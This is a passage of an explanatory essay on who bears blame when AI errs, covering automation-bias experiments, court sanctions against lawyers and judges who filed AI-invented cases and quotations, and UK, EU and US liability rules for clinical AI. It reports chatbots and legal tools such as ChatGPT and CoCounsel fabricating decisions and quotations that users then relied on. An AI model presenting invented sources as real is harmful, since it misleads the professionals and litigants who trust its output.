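Accountability can also make people more careful. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but adds that surprisingly little research has examined how accountability works when people deal with machines.

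An experiment described in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, shows how large the bias can be. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that signaled when to respond to a gauge or a point on a map. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. These were errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students made errors of commission by following an average of 3.9 of them.

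The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. They even underestimated the aid, guessing it was about 81 percent reliable when it was 94 percent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so generally distrusting a machine does not ensure that people check it. The aid did help overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

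Results with professionals were less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable, which had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

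It probably also matters whether people are judged by the result of a decision (outcome accountability) or have to explain how they reached it (process accountability). Suppose a hospital committee reviews a missed brain bleed. If it asks only whether there was a bleed, a radiologist who studied the scan carefully fares no better than one who glanced at it. Careful work offers some protection, even when the answer was wrong, if the committee asks whether the radiologist examined the area the AI flagged, considered the patient's symptoms and had a reason for rejecting the flag.

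Outcome accountability therefore gives professionals more reason to choose the mistake that others will punish less. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people know in advance that they will have to explain their process and don't know what their audience wants to hear. Aghazadeh and colleagues summarize research on auditors that fits the second condition. Auditors justify their conclusions more thoroughly when they don't know the reviewer's opinion, but when they know a supervisor's preference, they tend to produce evidence that agrees with it. A doctor who believes that jurors side with the AI is in a similar position to an auditor who knows the supervisor's preference.

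Malpractice law is formally closer to process accountability, but jurors judge the doctor's process knowing how the case ended. Process accountability is also weak if a hospital checks only that a form was completed, because a doctor can write "AI result reviewed" without thinking any harder about the patient.

### Knowing when to trust the machine

All these forms of accountability assume that a careful professional can tell good advice from bad. Shefali Patil and her co-authors have argued that this requires superhuman calibration from doctors, because they must avoid both relying on a system when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right.

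Suppose an AI sorts scans into normal and abnormal and classifies 90 out of 100 correctly. A doctor catches eight of its ten errors but wrongly overrules seven of its 90 correct answers. The doctor then gets 91 scans right, only one more than the AI alone, and may have to answer for all nine remaining mistakes, two from trusting the AI and seven from overruling it.

Knowing the tool's local error rate would help but might not be enough, since Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Reminders at the moment of disagreement, like those in Liu and Wu's experiment, can prompt people to use the information they have, but they can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

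A doctor can also avoid the problem by not consulting the AI. In Dai and Singh's model, doctors do this in uncertain cases, where a recommendation that contradicted them would put them at legal risk. This is harder to detect than defensive compliance or override because there is no recommendation on file to compare with the doctor's decision.

Avoiding AI protects a doctor only if nobody objects. The Brisbane trainee thought that ignoring an available tool would be close to negligence. The software there processed scans automatically, so radiologists couldn't stop it from producing a result. As more hospitals install AI this way, doctors will find it harder to avoid its advice and will have to explain more of their disagreements with it.

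## Lawyers sanctioned for citations invented by AI

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and reference numbers, and lawyers have repeatedly cited them in court. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a decision exists, whereas a doctor usually can't confirm an AI reading of a scan by looking something up. Judges have punished the lawyers and sometimes their firms, but not the companies that built the chatbots.

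### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

The first well-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York state court, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. The airline moved the case to a federal court where his lawyer was not admitted to practice. According to Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a colleague at the firm became the lawyer of record and vouched for the filings, while the first lawyer kept writing them.

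The firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT for the research. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, partly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record. In *Mata v. Avianca* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023), the judge included the firm because Rule 11, the federal rule on court filings, makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

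Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

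These numbers don't show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody counts the filings that cause no trouble. Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction.

### Ayinde: a trainee barrister and her supervisors

*Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, deals with two cases. In the first, Frederick Ayinde challenged a local council's failure to house him while it reviewed his application for help. A charity, Haringey Law Centre, represented him and hired Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, who wrote and signed the legal argument. In it, she cited five cases that do not exist and stated that the council had to provide housing during the review, although the statute provides only that it "may".

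The council's solicitor wrote twice to say he couldn't find the cases. Forey drafted a reply dismissing the problems as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it under its own name. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing it. The High Court did not decide whether she had used AI. It reasoned that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because such proceedings could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her. Instead it referred her to her regulator and asked the regulator to look at her supervision too. Her chambers, the group of barristers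 training her, disputed her claim that she had received little supervision.

The court cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had passed on every warning and done what her supervisor told her. It referred the supervising solicitor to his regulator because he had responded inadequately to the council's letters.

In the second case, the client did the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, for a claim of £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. His solicitor relied on the research without checking it. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge handling the case, which helped persuade the High Court that the solicitor had not meant to deceive. The court still referred him to his regulator for a "lamentable failure" to check.

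The judgment sets out a duty to check AI research against authoritative sources before using it. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. Forey's lack of textbooks and paid databases mitigated her conduct only marginally, because she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library. The court also told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

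### Johnson v. Dunn: three lawyers and five citations

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), Butler Snow, a large firm with ample resources, was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 the firm filed two routine motions, one to question Johnson under oath and one to make him hand over documents and answer written questions. The motions contained five false citations, which Johnson's lawyers noticed.

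William Cranford drafted both motions. His supervisor Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added the results without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion and only skimmed the second, though his name was on both.

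Judge Anna Manasco found the conduct of all three "tantamount to bad faith". She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them give a copy of her order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every case they were working on. She considered a fine too weak, since so many lawyers had made the same mistake after courts began imposing fines. When the firm pointed out that genuine cases supported the same arguments, she called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave no credit for it.

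Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, so their mistake was to trust a colleague. Manasco held that this did not change their duty, because even a spot check would have revealed the problem.

### Who inside the firm takes the blame

Manasco released Butler Snow without a penalty. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the incident, Butler Snow paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and the reviewers found no other fabrications.

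The type of motion may also have helped the firm. Rule 11, under which Mata's lawyers and their firm shared the penalty, does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence. Manasco therefore had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or its equivalent, and she found none by the firm.

Butler Snow's general counsel conceded that the firm's policy needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify anything they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it. Cranford was free to look up a case, but a junior lawyer who checks his boss's citations may seem not to trust him. The firm has promised to require that somebody check every citation, which would remove that awkwardness.

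Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another firm that escaped a penalty. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but the lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee misdescribed real cases in a filing and had to pay $2,500 personally. If courts spare every firm that has a policy, firms could write rules and leave individuals to take the blame for breaking them. Uber similarly banned phones in its test cars but seldom checked the video. The comparison seems unfair to Butler Snow, because a review of its other filings found no problems, but a court can't know whether a firm's other filings are sound unless somebody checks them.

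Courts also disagree about whether to fine lawyers who do little more than lend their names to a filing. Manasco cites a Wyoming case in which the court fined lawyers who had not seen the motion before a colleague filed it. In November 2026, a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

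### Judges who attributed errors to their staff

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors in them. The rulings misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges wrote to the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, to explain the errors. Henry Wingate of Mississippi said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Julien Neals of New Jersey said an intern had used ChatGPT.

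Both judges said that the rulings had not gone through their usual review (Reuters, 2025), but both had signed them (The Washington Times, 2025). In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argues that it ultimately doesn't matter which assistant made the error, since a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior.

The comparison is fair because Lunsford also assumed that somebody else had checked, and Manasco reprimanded him for it. Only a judge can issue an intern's bad draft as a ruling, so the judge had the better chance to stop the error. Rule 11 applies to lawyers, firms and parties, so it could not be used against a judge.

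Neals responded by banning AI in his chambers, and other judges and law professors criticized the ban in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A ban alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, since Neals had written, according to FedScoop, that the intern was already violating chambers policy. A working review would have caught the errors whether or not the intern followed the policy.

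### Are these lawyers in a moral crumple zone?

The lawyers meet the first condition of the three-part test, because they took most of the formal blame. They partly meet the third, because ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, had more control over how often the chatbot invented cases, and no judge penalized it in these rulings. But the lawyers controlled whether an invented case reached a judge. The judges were deciding whether lawyers had failed in their duties to the court, so their silence about OpenAI does not mean they thought it blameless.

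The second condition, having little real power to prevent the harm, is mostly not met. The lawyers who signed the filings could have looked up the cases first and removed any citation they couldn't find. Reeves had access to some of the best legal databases available and didn't open them, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had to act within minutes on misleading instruments.

A heavy workload is a weak excuse for skipping such a quick check. Haringey Law Centre was an overstretched charity, but the High Court noted that legal aid was paying for both a solicitor and a barrister in Ayinde's case. Workload does more to justify blaming supervisors as well. Forey said she had an extremely busy practice and that nobody checked her written work. If she was right, her chambers could have prevented the error about as easily as she could.

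### Real cases, false descriptions

The lawyers' defense is stronger when the error is subtler than an invented case. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court observed that AI errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid.

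In *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026), Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing a drug sentence, used CoCounsel, a tool from the trusted legal publisher Westlaw. A member of his staff uploaded the court documents, CoCounsel produced a draft, and Howe spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief cited only real authorities, but three of its quotations were made up. It also said that an earlier decision had reversed a sentence increase that the decision had actually upheld.

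Howe had never been disciplined in a 40-year career. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials who could discipline him. It held that lawyers must check the output of their tools, even those from "trusted legal technology providers", and that he should not have left staff to supervise the AI's work. Kegler Brown, a law firm, compares the ruling with one from another appeals court four days earlier and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish lawyers who fail to do so.

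A lawyer can reasonably expect more from a specialist product than from a general chatbot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools of this kind. Newer versions may do better, but users have less reason to check a tool that is usually right. Westlaw holds the text of the decisions, so it is better placed than its customers to build in a check on quotations. If it sells a tool that invents quotations, it deserves some of the blame, even though Howe could have found the error.

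Some lawyers may not know they are using AI. Kher points out that many public search tools now include it, so a warning to "check AI output" is less useful than a rule to check every citation, whatever its source.

### How the cost of checking affects blame

The easier an AI error is to catch, the fairer it is to hold the professional responsible for missing it. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. If looking up each one takes a minute, the lawyer can confirm in 20 minutes that they all exist. If reading the relevant part of each takes 15 minutes, checking that they support the argument takes five hours. A lawyer who skips the first check has almost no excuse. Skipping the second is still a failure, but the people who set the deadline and the budget share more of the responsibility for it.

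| Error | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Search the text of the decision |
| Real case with the wrong outcome | Read how the decision ended |
| Real case that doesn't support the argument | Read and understand the reasoning |
| Relevant case that the AI missed | Do the research again |

By this standard, Howe's errors were still fairly easy to catch, since he could have searched two decisions for the quotations and checked their outcomes. Misdescriptions can get past careful readers, though. The *Ayinde* judgment itself states that the judge in *Mata* imposed $5,000 on each lawyer and on the firm, but the three shared a single $5,000 penalty.

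How hard it is to check a citation also depends on who is checking. The *Ayinde* judgment describes a taxpayer, representing herself, who gave a tribunal nine fake decisions and didn't know she could have looked them up on free websites. A lawyer can't plausibly claim not to know about those websites.

Errors about facts can take longer to find than errors about law, because checking testimony means going through the trial record, which can run to thousands of pages. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer can search the record for a quotation. But if an AI summary omits testimony that would have helped the client, the lawyer has no words to search for and can find the omission only by reading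 the full record.

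## Britain and the European Union: who pays for harm from clinical AI

A hospital doctor in England who relies on a faulty AI reading will probably never pay the patient anything, whereas lawyers who filed invented citations often had to pay the fines themselves. Suppose the radiologist who missed the breast tumor after an AI tool marked the mammogram as normal works for an NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run National Health Service hospitals in England.

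### The patient sues the trust

The patient would normally sue the trust, as the radiologist's employer. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, would pay any damages. Its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that its indemnity schemes, which work much like insurance for NHS bodies, cover care that involves AI. The schemes apply even if staff used AI in a way the trust had not approved, as long as the staff were treating NHS patients as part of their jobs. NHS Resolution thinks patients are "far more likely" to sue the NHS body than the developer.

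The patient still has to prove negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. This legal statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing English law applies to unintended harm from AI. According to *FutureProof* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the statement does not bind the courts but will probably influence them heavily.

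The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no need for a special legal framework for AI. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did (the Bolam test) and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis (the Bolitho test). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that Bolam will remain central when a doctor has used AI. A judge applies the tests after hearing from medical experts, without a jury, so the American mock-juror experiments are a weak guide to English trials.

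NHS Resolution expects disputes over whether the clinician exercised independent judgment, followed the training and guidance for the tool, and took account of its known limits. A radiologist who barely glanced at the mammogram would do badly on the first point. One who studied it properly might do well on all three, and the trust would then have no negligent employee to answer for.

The patient might still win, because a hospital also owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot pass to a contractor. Mandagere (2026) describes the taskforce's example in *You could be liable for not using AI*: a trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is integral to the care it has taken on.

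It is less clear how far this duty extends. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* interprets the statement to mean that a trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking every reasonable step to keep patients safe. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, explain that a non-delegable duty makes an organization answer for its contractor's negligence. On that reading, the patient's chances depend on who was careless:

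| Who was careless? | Does the trust owe the patient damages? | Can the trust recover from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only | Yes, as the employer | Probably not |
| Developer only | Probably, under its non-delegable duty | Yes, unless their contract prevents it |
| Both | Yes | In part, unless their contract prevents it |
| Nobody | Probably not | Nothing to recover |

The last row could include many patients. Suppose a well-made tool misses 50 of every 1,000 cancers, and careful radiologists catch 40 of those. The other ten patients lose valuable time, and negligence law may give them nothing because everyone did their job properly.

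The patient must also show that reasonable care would have changed the outcome, which is difficult if nobody can reproduce what the tool did. The taskforce suggests that experts could run the system again with different inputs. If evidence is missing because the developer or the professional failed to keep proper records, a judge may view the patient's evidence more favorably. NHS Resolution advises trusts to record which version of a tool was in use at any time, and why clinicians followed or overrode its advice.

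### Recovering the money from the developer

Once the trust has compensated the patient, it can try to recover some or all of the money from the developer. The contract between them may provide for this. If it doesn't, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a party liable for an injury claim a fair share of the damages from another party liable for the same injury. Suppose the damages are £200,000 and a judge considers the developer 60 percent responsible. The trust could recover £120,000, but a contract clause capping the developer's liability might reduce that to, say, £50,000.

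The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, told an Irish consultation that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility by contract (Law Society of Ireland, *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance*, 2026). NHS Resolution urges NHS bodies to agree on a clear way to recover money and to make manufacturers carry enough indemnity cover. If a trust signs a contract without these protections, the public may have to pay for the developer's mistake.

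The 1978 Act also helps the trust only if the developer was liable to the patient. In the taskforce's view, the developer of a radiology tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer's duty is therefore most likely to exist where the radiologist had the least chance of preventing the harm. A breach must still be proved, and Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

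A company that makes a general-purpose model is harder to hold liable. The taskforce thinks such a company is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it could not foresee. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that the taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

### What still falls on the doctor

NHS indemnity does not protect a doctor's license. The health service magazine HSJ (2026) obtained the first figures on complaints to professional regulators about clinicians' alleged misuse of AI. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, received eight complaints in 2025, each about a different doctor. It closed six after an initial review and investigated the other two, one of which was closed by July 2026. It received six more complaints, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery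 Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. One of the five led to a full investigation.

These numbers are tiny for a profession in which AI is already common, and most of the 2025 complaints about doctors led to no action. The numbers may be a poor measure of how often AI harms patients, since a patient may never learn that a doctor used it. The General Medical Council's guidance makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI, so the tool's mistake would not be a sufficient defense for a doctor under investigation.

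Negligence claims usually take longer to appear. NHS Resolution calls AI "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and wants to hear about potential claims early. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that it may take years to learn how many claims the current growth in AI will produce. The small number of claims so far is therefore weak evidence that the tools are safe.

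Private work is a bigger financial risk for the doctor. The NHS schemes cover private patients if the trust earns the income, but not if the clinician does. A radiologist who reads scans in private practice therefore needs separate cover. The schemes also don't pay to defend a clinician against criminal charges of gross negligence.

Doctors may also be liable for not using AI. The taskforce suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use a system that is highly effective at finding tumors and available at a reasonable cost. But NHS radiologists rarely decide what their hospital buys, so if the trust declined to pay for the tool, it would make more sense to examine the trust's decision than the radiologist's. The example is more convincing if the tool was already installed and the radiologist ignored it.

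### Are clinicians becoming "liability sinks"?

Lawton and colleagues object to the usual arrangement in which an AI recommends a decision and a clinician approves it. They argue that the clinician can become a "sense check" on the machine, bearing liability without enough understanding of the recommendation or practical control over how the system produced it. They also worry about the distress clinicians feel after a patient is harmed.

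Medical Protection took up the argument in June 2026, warning that doctors who follow a wrong AI suggestion could be "wholly liable" for the harm. One of its hypothetical cases closely resembles the missed breast tumor. An AI screens a man's chest X-ray and highlights nothing. A radiologist, reassured, reports no significant abnormality, and six months later the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones. In another case, a family doctor follows an AI's advice to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient has a serious bleed. Medical Protection argues that the developer should share liability in both cases.

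It wants the government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that patients would not have to prove the developer was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 already imposes strict liability for defective products, but it mainly covers physical goods. Clyde & Co think that AI built into radiology equipment might qualify, while a chatbot probably would not. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the same model inside a scanner or as separate software.

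"Wholly liable" is misleading for a doctor employed by the NHS, because the trust is usually the defendant and public money pays the damages. It fits a doctor in private practice better. Medical Protection helps its members with such claims, so it has an interest in making developers pay more. But strict liability for developers would also benefit the NHS, because a trust seeking a contribution from a developer could rely on a defect in the software without proving negligence.

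Under strict liability, a careless radiologist could still be liable alongside the developer. Patients might not change whom they sue first, since negligence may still be easier to prove than a defect. Lawton and colleagues' concern about control would also remain. A white paper that Medical Protection supported in 2025 proposes a more direct remedy, which is for AI tools to give clinicians information instead of recommendations until the law changes.

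The Department of Health and Social Care said it would review Medical Protection's proposals, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability law, including whether it should cover software. Medical Protection expected a public consultation in the second half of 2026.

### The EU treats software as a product

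The European Union has already made the change that Medical Protection wants. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and gives member countries until December 9, 2026, to bring their laws into line. The directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's computers, inside a device or in the cloud. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), strict liability will apply to companies that supply software commercially. Free and open-source software is exempt if it doesn't come from a business.

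A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. For AI, a court can consider how the system learns after its sale, how it interacts with users and how well it resists cyberattacks. A developer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update while it still controls the software.

One wrong result doesn't prove a defect. Suppose a developer states that its tool finds 90 of every 100 breast cancers. A patient whose cancer it missed may be one of the expected ten. If the hospital's records show that the tool finds only 70 of every 100 there, the patient has a much stronger case, especially if the developer gave no warning that performance might fall.

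The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court can presume what the patient has shown to be likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

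If the mammogram claim arose in Munich, the patient could sue the developer under the directive without showing that anyone was careless, so she might recover damages in some cases that would fail in England. The developer could not exclude its liability to her by contract or reduce it by blaming the radiologist. She could still sue the hospital for negligence under German law, and the clinician would still owe her a duty of care.

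The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after the changeover. A tool a hospital installed in 2024 would stay under the old law, although a substantial later modification might bring it under the new one. Medical AI can remain in use for years, so the old rules will probably apply to many claims for some time.

Some countries are also late. Germany published its new law on October 27, 2026. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but Januschewsky found that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. An EU directive generally cannot impose duties on private companies until a country puts it into national law, so Austrian patients may have to wait.

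Britain does not have to follow the directive, but Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from December 9 under the post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast might then be able to bring a product liability claim over standalone software when a patient in Liverpool could not.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, including claims against hospitals and other users. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly sets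 out what companies and users must do to prevent harm, and it does not give injured patients a general right to compensation.

### The AI Act's human-oversight duties

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. An organization that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. AI that needs independent approval as a medical device generally counts as high-risk.

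These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation gave standalone high-risk systems 16 more months, until December 2, 2027, and left the oversight requirements unchanged. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028. A radiology tool that goes on sale in January 2027 could therefore fall under the new product liability rules about 19 months before the oversight duties apply.

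Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this puts too much of the burden on developers, because automation bias also depends on where and how people use the system. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. A regulator would also struggle to prove whether a particular radiologist was aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and to hold both developers and users accountable.

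Awareness may also be too weak a safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, though the training may have helped somewhat.

### Can oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggested people could not do reliably. He argues that such policies can make matters worse. A government agency can justify using a flawed tool by promising that a person will check it, and when the tool fails, blame can shift from the agency and the developer to that person. Green shows how a rule meant to protect the public could, before any accident happens, put an operator in position to take the blame Elish described.

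Green's argument still applies to a hospital that installs a poor tool because a doctor will sign every report, even though he studied government algorithms and a radiologist has more expertise than many of the officials who use them. Under his proposal, before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

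*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about oversight than Green but shares some of the same concerns. It warns that a badly designed system can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. In its framework, an overseer needs to understand when to intervene and be able to do so, and oversight extends beyond the clinician using the tool. For a tool that detects brain bleeds, a senior radiologist could audit past decisions while a safety officer watches for a decline in accuracy. Someone must also have the authority to have the model retrained. If the tool begins missing a certain kind of bleed, these people can see a pattern that a radiologist reading one scan at a time would probably not notice.

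Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand under what conditions this design for oversight works. The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from trials of particular tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so radiologists did not seem to be missing other cancers while finding the extra ones.

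Those results support using that system in that screening program. They don't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, and Green doubts that people can do this reliably. A hospital could test this by including images with known AI errors in a trial and counting how many of the errors its radiologists catch at normal working speed. If the radiologists missed most of the errors, the hospital would have good reason to change the workflow or the tool before making a radiologist answer for the result.

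## The United States: proposals to shift liability for clinical AI

Most American doctors rely on malpractice insurance that they or their employers buy, and have no public scheme like the NHS's. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most states the care provider is liable when something goes wrong, whether or not AI was involved (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

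Suppose an American hospital requires its radiologists to read every mammogram with an AI tool. The tool labels a mammogram normal even though it shows a tumor. A radiologist uses the tool as its developer intended, studies the image and misses the tumor too. Doctors' leaders and members of Congress disagree about who should pay the patient.

### Why it is hard to sue the developer

One obstacle to claims against developers is the "learned intermediary" rule, which most states apply in cases about drugs and medical devices. Under this rule, the maker has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. If the developer told the radiologist that its tool often misses small tumors, the patient may have no claim that the warning was inadequate, even if she never heard it.

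A license agreement can have a similar effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. By that reasoning, developers can protect themselves through license terms that patients never see.

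In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked for patterns in more than 800 court cases about AI and ordinary software. In the cases about health care injuries, patients blamed software that hospitals used to manage care, doctors who had relied on a wrong recommendation, or software inside devices such as surgical robots. A patient who claims a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That is feasible for a confusing order screen, but much harder for a model whose errors nobody can trace to a particular design choice.

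Courts may be growing more willing to hold AI companies responsible. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating its app as a product for claims about its design. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But the teenager used the chatbot directly, without a doctor as intermediary, so the ruling doesn't remove the main obstacle for patients.

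Federal approval can also block a claim. States may not add their own safety requirements to those that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets for a medical device, and a successful lawsuit can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred a patient's claims over a catheter that had ruptured in a coronary artery. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a patient's claims over a pacemaker go ahead because the FDA had cleared it only as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, in a review that focused on equivalence rather than safety.

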